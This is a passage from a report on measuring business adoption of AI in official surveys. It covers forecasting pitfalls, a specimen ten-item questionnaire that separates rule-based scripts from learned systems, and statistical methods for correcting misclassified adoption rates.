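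The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024) uses a similar method with more generous assumptions. In its main scenarios, adoption reaches 23% or 40% after ten years, and annual productivity growth is 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

Using survey rates in such a model would give a badly wrong result. The OECD's rate stands for AI doing the tasks it is suited to, while a business counts in BTOS if somebody used a chatbot once in the past fortnight. By that measure, 24.6% of US businesses used AI by October 2026, which is already above the lower OECD assumption. A forecaster who treated the two figures as the same thing would conclude that a decade of adoption had happened in two years and that most of the gain should have arrived.

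Bick and colleagues avoid this problem by asking workers how much time AI saved them. They estimate that it saved 2.3% of all US work hours in early 2026 and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the six European countries they surveyed. From this they infer that AI has raised American productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points relative to those countries. The weak step is inferring output from hours saved, because workers may spend the saved time on something less useful or on nothing.

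### Whether general-purpose models will also spread slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI will diffuse slowly. They distinguish the invention of a new method from the development of products based on it, people's first use of those products, and the reorganisation of work that makes their use productive. They argue that new methods can arrive quickly, but that the later stages depend on how fast people, firms and laws change. They expect caution to slow these stages further where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

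Electrification is their main historical example. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor gained the owner little. The large gains came only after firms had redesigned buildings and jobs around small motors, which took decades. Goldschlag reports that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. Robots have spread more slowly, with 12% of US manufacturing plants using them 60 years after the first one was installed.

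Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on AI is largely about how intensively people use it. Worker surveys from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Classifying AI systems more accurately would not rebut this argument, because the surveys already asked about generative AI alone.

One reply is that those hours have grown, since Bick and colleagues' 5.2% for early 2026 is above the top of the earlier range. But the figure was 5.3% in August, so there is little sign of growth since then, unless differences between the two surveys hide it.

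Another reply is that factories are the wrong comparison, because an electric motor has to be bought, installed and wired in, while a language model can be used through a browser. Goldschlag notes that the share of American adults using social media rose from 5% to over 40% between 2005 and 2010. Generative AI has also spread faster at work than computers did. The share of workers using a computer at work rose from 24.6% to 49.8% between 1984 and 1997, about two points a year. Use of generative AI at work rose by about 3.6 points a year between August 2024 and August 2026, from almost nothing in late 2022.

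In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Scott Alexander argued that professionals were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for institutional approval. He also argued that AI companies could automate their own research first, and that the most important effects might not depend on adoption elsewhere. If he is right on the second point, surveys of firms would not detect the adoption that matters most, because the few companies involved would not visibly change a national rate.

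The evidence on first use now favours the critics, because general-purpose models have reached large numbers of workers faster than computers did. Narayanan and Kapoor's position on the reorganisation of work has held up better, and their forecast of slow economic effects depends on that stage rather than on first use.

### What better classification would fix

If statisticians knew which kind of system each "yes" in a survey referred to, dilution and relabelling would largely disappear, because forecasters could track general-purpose models separately. Forecasters could also apply a separate gain to each kind of system instead of using an average. Attenuation would shrink but remain, since some managers would still not know what their staff use. Forecasters would still need other data on how much people use AI, what they use it for and how long the benefits take to appear.

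The largest remaining problem is probably that adoption figures don't measure how much people use AI. In the worker survey, 43% of Americans used generative AI, but it took up 5.2% of work hours and saved 2.3%. A forecast based on the 43% figure could be wrong by a factor of eight even if every respondent had classified the software correctly.

Reported effects on jobs did not grow in proportion to measured adoption either. Tabarrok compares the two BTOS supplements. In the first, 2.8% of businesses said that AI had increased their total employment and 2.6% said that it had decreased it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%. The share reporting any change in employment therefore fell slightly, while the measured adoption rate more than tripled, partly because of the wording.

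The economic effect also depends on which tasks firms use AI for. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas) reviews studies in which the gains range from modest to more than 50% depending on the task, and finds no convincing sign of them yet in national productivity figures. In the second supplement, 65% of firms whose workers used generative AI limited it to three or fewer tasks. Goldschlag adds that 10% of AI-using firms had AI take over tasks that workers used to do, and that 71% of firms that automated anything said it was a "small number" of tasks. A survey could accurately record "language model" for all these firms without distinguishing a firm that drafts adverts with AI from one that writes most of its software with it.

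Lags are the hardest to deal with because they can make a useful technology look harmful. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a Census Bureau working paper on manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, found that AI reduced productivity and profits at first and raised performance later. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that adopters lose 2% for two years and gain 6% after that. If the number of users doubles every year, three quarters of them are always in their first two years, so the average gain across all users is zero, and faster growth would make it negative.

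Forecasters also have to choose a date from which to count the lag. Highfill and Samuels, in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI raised productivity under one assumption about when it became widespread, but their results were less robust when they changed the timing. Knowing when firms adopted each kind of system would help. A manufacturer that installed machine vision in 2017 should be past its losses by now, while one that bought an AI assistant last spring may be just beginning them. A single start date for "AI" puts both at the same point on the curve.

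## Designing a survey that separates rules from learning

Forecasters would need fewer corrections if surveys recorded which kinds of system each firm uses. Most of the questions are easy to write, but finding out how often the answers are wrong is harder. A statistical office that skips that work could publish separate figures for rules and learning that are no more reliable than the single figure they replaced.

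### Choosing what to ask

In most AI surveys, a manager whose firm runs only scripts has no place to report them except as AI. The simplest fix is to ask first about automation of any kind, with a separate answer for rule-based tools. Eurostat did something slightly similar in 2020, when it spread its AI questions across the parts of the form on robotics and big data. It had found the proposed definitions of AI too complicated, according to *AI measurement in ICT usage surveys* (Ek and Montagnier, 2021). Starting with automation makes the form longer for firms without AI, but their answers show how common rule-based automation is, which lists of AI systems can't show.

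The respondent then names up to five applications the firm relies on most, with the product and supplier of each. This follows Castellacci's argument that firm-level figures should be built up from individual applications. Five should be enough for most firms, since most AI users in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* used it in three business functions or fewer. Scripts will lengthen the list, though, and large firms will leave out their less-used applications.

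Trained coders, not respondents, decide which technique each application uses. Statistical offices already classify occupations this way, with a coder assigning a category to the job title each person writes down. Coding costs money and delays publication. Coders also make mistakes, so two of them should independently classify some of the same answers. A language model could classify the answers first, as Claude Opus 5 did for Castellacci, with a person reviewing the results.

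Coders can't rely on product names alone, because many robotic process automation packages now include blocks that call language models. The form also needs a few plain questions about how the software behaves, such as whether staff or the supplier wrote its rules. A manager can often answer these without knowing what a neural network is. They are less precise than technical questions, and some answers will contradict each other, but coders can use the contradictions to identify responses that need checking.

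The form should also record the business function, how often the firm uses the application and what share of the work the application does. The share of work is the least reliable of these because few firms measure it. Broad bands are better than exact percentages, which would be falsely precise.

The survey should allow "do not know" as an answer, because managers who have to guess about bought software will introduce errors that nobody can see. A high share of these answers makes the rate less certain, so the office should publish that share next to the rate. For embedded AI, the OECD survey with BCG and INSEAD asked whether a firm used AI "actively or passively", but managers can report passive use only if they have noticed it. It is probably better to ask whether suppliers have added new features to existing software, and to ask for the names of the main packages so that coders can check.

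Who answers a survey matters as much as how the questions are worded. Statistics Sweden sent its surveys to heads of IT, financial controllers and research specialists, and Ek and Montagnier report that the agency considered it essential to tell them to ask colleagues for help. Asking colleagues slows replies, but it is needed because a financial controller usually can't find AI in the accounts.

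### A specimen questionnaire

The ten items below combine these choices. They cover one month, because a two-week period would miss some monthly jobs, such as preparing accounts. The respondent answers items 3 to 8 once for each application named in item 2.

| Item | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the last month, did this business use software to do any of these things automatically? (a) Repeat fixed steps, such as copying invoice details between programs. (b) Apply rules that people wrote, such as checking applications against a policy. (c) Predict, score or detect something, such as fraud or faulty parts. (d) Write, summarise, translate, or make images or code when someone describes what they want. (e) Anything else (please describe). | Yes, no or do not know for each |
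| 2 | Which automatic tasks does the business rely on most? Name up to five. For each, give the product and supplier (or "made in-house") and any outside service it calls, such as ChatGPT or Claude. | Written answer |
| 3 | Did people write out the steps or rules it follows? | Yes, our staff; yes, the supplier; for part of the task; no; do not know |
| 4 | Did anyone use past records or examples to set it up, such as payments already marked as fraud? | Yes; no; do not know |
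| 5 | Can staff give it a different kind of task just by describing the task in their own words? | Yes; no; do not know |
| 6 | Which part of the business uses it most? | Finance; sales and marketing; customer service; production; IT; other |
| 7 | How often did the business use it in the last month? | Constantly; daily; weekly; less often; do not know |
| 8 | Of all the work of this kind in the business, about how much does the software do? | Under 10%; 10–49%; 50–89%; 90% or more; do not know |
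| 9 | Have suppliers added features that write, summarise, answer questions or make predictions to software the business already had? Please also name your main office, accounting and customer-management packages. | Yes, and staff used them last month; yes, but nobody used them; no; do not know |
| 10 | Would you call any of the software you have reported artificial intelligence (AI)? If so, which? | Yes; no; do not know |

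The term "AI" appears only in item 10, so it can't influence the earlier answers. That item also shows which rule-based tools managers think of as AI, which a yes/no question about adoption can't show.

Coders would normally classify an application as a general-purpose model if the answer to item 5 is yes or if the application calls such a model. They would classify the remaining applications as narrow learned systems if the answer to item 4 is yes, and as rule-based otherwise. They would also mark hybrids so that analysts could count them separately. If product documentation conflicts with the manager's answer, coders would follow the documentation.

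The lender's technology manager might answer as follows:

| System | Did people write the rules? | Past examples? | New tasks by description? | Share of work | Coder's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice robot | Yes, our staff | No | No | 90% or more | Rule-based |
| Credit check | Yes, our staff | No | No | 50–89% | Rule-based |
| Fraud score | No | Yes | No | 90% or more | Narrow learned |
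| Menu chatbot | Do not know | Do not know | No | 10–49% | Rule-based |
| Assistant | No | Do not know | Yes | Under 10% | General-purpose |

The manager doesn't know how the chatbot works because the lender bought it from a vendor that sells it as "AI". The coder finds preset replies in the product manual and classifies the chatbot as rule-based. The lender is therefore recorded as having three rule-based applications, one narrow learned system and one general-purpose model. In item 10 the manager calls all five "AI", so the office also learns that three of those labels are wrong if "AI" means learned systems.

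If an employee later adds a language-model block to the invoice robot, the questions about behaviour work less well. Staff still can't give the robot a new kind of task, so the answer to item 5 stays "no" even though a general-purpose model now does part of the work. The coder would have to rely on the outside service named in item 2, and if the manager has forgotten about that service, the survey will record the robot as an ordinary script.

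### Testing the wording

The cheapest test is a cognitive interview, which checks how people understand the questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), written for the second AI supplement, told interviewers to ask managers what they would include and exclude, what AI meant to them, and whether a colleague would have been a better person to ask. If a manager said that employees didn't use AI, the interviewer would show them the question about generative AI and ask whether they wanted to change their answer. The number who changed their answer shows how many interviewees the general question had missed.

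Researchers should test the specimen questions on firms whose software they already know, including some that use only scripts, so that they can tell when a manager's answer is wrong and not only when the manager is confused. Even a few interviews can reveal a lot. Statistics Sweden tested its definition of AI on 15 firms and five public bodies, and Ek and Montagnier report that people who didn't work directly with digital technology concentrated on the examples more than the definition. The office concluded that a survey must avoid presenting its examples in a way that makes them look like requirements. A manager whose firm copies customer addresses between programs might make that mistake with item 1, answering no because the example mentions invoices.

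Twenty interviews can't show how common a misunderstanding is. To find out, the office needs to assign different wordings to firms at random and compare the results. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, show that this works even with paper forms. They studied hiring through a survey by ZEW, a German economic research institute. Before printing the forms, they randomly assigned each of 11,748 firms one of two versions. They split recent participants between the versions first, then the other firms, so that likely respondents would be spread evenly. The two versions drew 705 and 730 usable replies from broadly similar firms.

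An experiment of that size would reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in adoption. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 17% and 20%, the office would need roughly 2,600 replies per wording, which means contacting 26,000 firms per wording at a 10% response rate. Useful comparisons include asking item 10 before item 1 and giving different examples. An experiment can show that two wordings give different rates, but somebody has to inspect the firms' software to find out which rate is closer to the truth.

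### Correcting the measured rate

In a validation sample, experts inspect the systems of some surveyed firms, on site or remotely, and classify each system. They should do this soon after the survey, before the software changes, and without seeing the firm's answers. Comparing their findings with the survey answers gives estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the shares of users and non-users that the survey records correctly.

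The correction rearranges the earlier formula for the measured rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out the last product and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

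true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the measured rate is 8.25%, sensitivity is 70% and specificity is 95%, the true rate is 0.0325 / 0.65, or 5.0%. If specificity is 93%, the true rate is 0.0125 / 0.63, or 2.0%, so a two-point error in specificity cuts the estimate by more than half. Sensitivity matters much less here because non-users far outnumber users. With specificity at 95%, a sensitivity of 60% gives an estimate of 5.9%, and a sensitivity of 80% gives 4.3%.

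The formula can also give impossible results. At a specificity of 90%, the estimated true rate would be −2.9%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result means the error rates don't fit the measured rate, perhaps because they come from a different population. Since 8.25% of all firms answered yes, specificity must be at least 91.75% unless the survey does worse than chance.

### How many firms to inspect

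The uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the survey sample and from both estimated error rates. Edwards and colleagues give this formula for the variance, where *n* is the number of surveyed firms, *u* the number of true users inspected and *v* the number of true non-users inspected:

variance = [measured × (1 − measured) / *n* + sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × true² / *u* + specificity × (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)² / *v*] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

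The table applies it to a survey of 10,000 firms with the error rates above and a true rate of 5%. The margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives an approximate 95% interval.

| Firms inspected at random | True users among them | Margin around the 5% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | ±5.1 points |
| 500 | 25 | ±3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | ±2.4 points |
| 2,000 | 100 | ±1.8 points |
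| 5,000 | 250 | ±1.3 points |

Even with 1,000 inspections, the true rate could be between about 2.6% and 7.4%. If each inspection took an expert half a day, the survey would require 500 days of expert work.

A small validation sample can leave the corrected rate very uncertain, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. In a study of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data were compatible with any rate from zero to almost 10%. The estimate of specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The usual interval can also be misleading. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* describes Rogan and Gladen's version as known to perform poorly. One alternative is to resample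 the survey and inspection data many times and see how much the corrected rate varies.

A different calculation gives a more precise estimate from the same inspections. In the example, 42.4% of the firms that say yes are true users, as are 1.6% of those that say no. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formulas for the related predictive values, which are the shares of yes and no answers that are correct. Weighting the two shares of true users by the number of yes and no answers gives 5.0% again. With 1,000 randomly chosen inspections, the margin falls to ±1.2 points. If the experts instead choose to inspect 300 firms that said yes and 700 that said no, it is about ±1.0 points.

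Predictive values, however, go out of date when adoption changes. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning*, analysed this problem for statistics that computers produce by classifying data such as aerial photographs. If the true rate in the survey example rose from 5% to 15% while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the old predictive values would give an estimate of 7.7%, while the formula based on sensitivity and specificity would give the correct 15%. More inspections in the original year would not fix this error. Meertens and colleagues prove that even when a classifier is right for 95% of each group, predictive values from an earlier period miss at least 19% of any change.

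An office should use predictive values in the year of the inspections, and sensitivity and specificity for later surveys until it can inspect again. Neither method is reliable if managers change their minds about what counts as AI, because that changes the error rates. Repeating the inspections every year or two seems reasonable while vendors are still renaming their products.

### Three kinds of system

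With three kinds of system, there are more ways to be wrong, so a single sensitivity and specificity aren't enough. Suppose the office classifies applications as rule-based, narrow learned or general-purpose, with hybrids counted under their most general learned component. Inspections might show that the survey records each kind like this (the numbers are invented):

| True kind | Recorded as rule-based | Recorded as narrow learned | Recorded as general-purpose |
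|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Narrow learned | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| General-purpose | 5% | 5% | 90% |

If *R*, *N* and *G* are the true shares, each column of the table gives an equation for a recorded share:

recorded rule-based = 0.80*R* + 0.20*N* + 0.05*G*

recorded narrow learned = 0.15*R* + 0.70*N* + 0.05*G*

recorded general-purpose = 0.05*R* + 0.10*N* + 0.90*G*

Suppose the recorded shares are 45.5%, 23% and 31.5%. Solving the equations gives true shares of 50%, 20% and 30%. Each recorded share is within 4.5 percentage points of the true one, although the survey misclassified 19% of the applications. In matrix form, the true shares equal the inverse of the transposed error table multiplied by the recorded shares. Meertens and colleagues use this form for two categories, and it also works for three.

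Each row of the error table needs its own inspections, and the estimated share of the smallest category is usually the most sensitive to mistakes in the largest category's row. If the survey actually recorded only 10% of rule-based applications as narrow learned, and 85% correctly, the same answers would imply a narrow learned share of 24% instead of 20%. Inspecting only the language models because they are the most interesting would therefore save effort but could distort the estimates. The method also fails if respondents can't distinguish two of the kinds at all, because the equations then have no single solution.

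### Running old and new wordings side by side

When an office introduces a better questionnaire, it should keep using the old one on part of the sample for a while. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (van den Brakel and Roels, 2010) calls this a parallel run and considers it a reliable way to separate real change from the effect of a redesign, but says it generally takes large samples under both designs. The US government used parallel runs when it redesigned its main labour-force and crime-victimisation surveys.

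BTOS was large enough in November 2025 to test both wordings for the national rate. A panel of 200,000 businesses with a 10% response rate gives 20,000 replies. If half of the businesses had received each wording, the difference between 10% and 17% would have had a margin of error of about ±0.9 points after a single two-week round, ignoring the effect of weighting. The Bureau could then have reported how much of the jump came from the wording, instead of leaving researchers to infer it.

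Smaller groups would take longer, because the margin for a size class with 1,000 replies per round would be about ±4.2 points. The effect of the BTOS change clearly differed by firm size, so several months of parallel data would be worth collecting. During that time, each wording would have only half the sample, and the office would have to suppress more of the detailed figures to protect confidentiality. Goldschlag reports that about 28% of state-level BTOS observations are already missing for this reason.

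If there was no parallel run, statisticians can estimate the break from the series itself, as van den Brakel and Roels did for a Dutch survey on social participation and the environment. But they could then mistake a real jump in AI use for an effect of the new questionnaire if both happened in the same month. This risk is greater for AI use than for most things statistical offices measure.

### Existing proposals

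The slides on the EU surveys at the ITU symposium accurately describe most of these difficulties, including the need to cover new developments while keeping the time series consistent, but they don't offer a solution. Item 1 would address the confusion between algorithms and AI, and a parallel run would protect the time series, though both cost more than adding another technology to the existing list.

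In ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence* (2025), experts convened by the agency went further and recommended that household surveys ask only about conscious use, meaning use that people know involves AI. That is sensible for households, because few people could say whether a recommendation on their phone came from a learned model. Statistics Sweden likewise told firms to leave out unintentional use, such as the use of online search engines.

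The rule is less helpful for firms because it excludes embedded AI instead of measuring it and doesn't prevent false yes answers. The lender's manager could still answer yes, knowing that the firm uses a menu chatbot that the vendor calls AI. The experts' suggested definition also includes technologies that imitate logical reasoning, so it would probably count expert systems. They do advise keeping technical language out of the questionnaire, which limits how much that wording affects the answers.

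Their advice on the form of questions is better. They favour asking about particular activities, such as translating text, or areas of life, such as education, over asking "Have you used AI?" People recognise activities more easily, but a list of activities goes out of date sooner. The specimen uses both approaches, with activities in item 1 and business functions in item 6. As they suggest, it also includes an open-ended answer for uses the designers didn't think of.

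Goldschlag's report for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, makes eleven recommendations, including asking about AI in the ABS every year, running BTOS supplements more often and adding AI questions to the main US household survey of employment. These changes would provide more frequent data and make it easier to study jobs. But none of the recommendations would require firms to report which kind of system they use, so the new figures would still count scripts and language models together wherever the wording allowed it.

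One of his proposals could nevertheless make validation cheaper. He wants AI companies to share information about their business customers with statistical agencies, under strict privacy rules. An agency could then estimate sensitivity for general-purpose models, without visiting any firms, by checking how many known customers had answered no to item 1(d). The customer lists would be much less useful for estimating specificity, because a firm missing from them might be using a free chatbot or a model inside other software. Specificity has the larger effect on the corrected rate when adoption is low, so experts would still need to inspect some firms.

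The ZEW survey asks about "AI-supported workflow automation, for example invoice processing or customer-service chatbots". The lender's scripted invoice robot and menu chatbot fit both examples, and only the words "AI-supported" exclude them. If less technical respondents rely mainly on examples, as they did in Sweden, this item will get more false yes answers than the EU item on AI-based RPA. The problem is probably smaller in ZEW's case, because its forms go to chief executives and the survey has a separate item for generative AI. It would be clearer to drop "AI-supported" and add a follow-up question about who wrote the rules.

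### Burden, bought software and ageing categories

Ten items are a lot for a voluntary survey. If ticking a box takes ten seconds and writing an answer takes thirty, a firm with one application would need about three minutes and the lender about nine. The U.S. Census Bureau estimates that BTOS takes nine minutes on average, so adding the items would roughly double the lender's time. People with the most systems to report would be the most likely to give up, which would bias the results as well as lower the response rate.

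An online form could reduce the lender's time to about six minutes by asking for details of only two of its five applications, chosen at random. Each of those two would count 2.5 times in the totals. This makes figures for a single firm useless but gives correct averages across many firms. The office could also send the full questionnaire to just one BTOS panel a year, which would still produce around 20,000 replies, and ask everyone else only items 1 and 10.

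A more serious objection is that managers may not know what is in the software they buy, and no wording can make them report what they don't know. Asking for product names helps, because a coder can look up an accounting package once and apply the result to thousands of firms that use it. But the lookup shows only what the package can do, not whether a firm has switched the feature on. Suppliers also change their software without telling customers, so each entry in the coders' product list needs a date. The office should publish a separate upper estimate that includes embedded AI nobody reports using, because adding it to the main rate would count nearly every firm with an office software subscription as an AI user.

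The categories will also become outdated, and item 5 may do so fastest. Once suppliers have added an assistant to most business software, managers will be able to say that staff can give almost any product new tasks in their own words. Item 5 would then no longer separate a payroll program with a chat window from a system in which a language model does most of the work. Share of work would become more informative, especially if the office asked about the assistant separately from the rest of the product.

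Keeping the written answers as well as the codes is the best protection against later changes in categories. If an office in 2030 wants a category for scripts that a language model wrote, coders could reread the product names and descriptions from earlier years and reclassify the answers, though they couldn't do so in every case. They couldn't do this at all if the survey had stored only "uses AI: yes".
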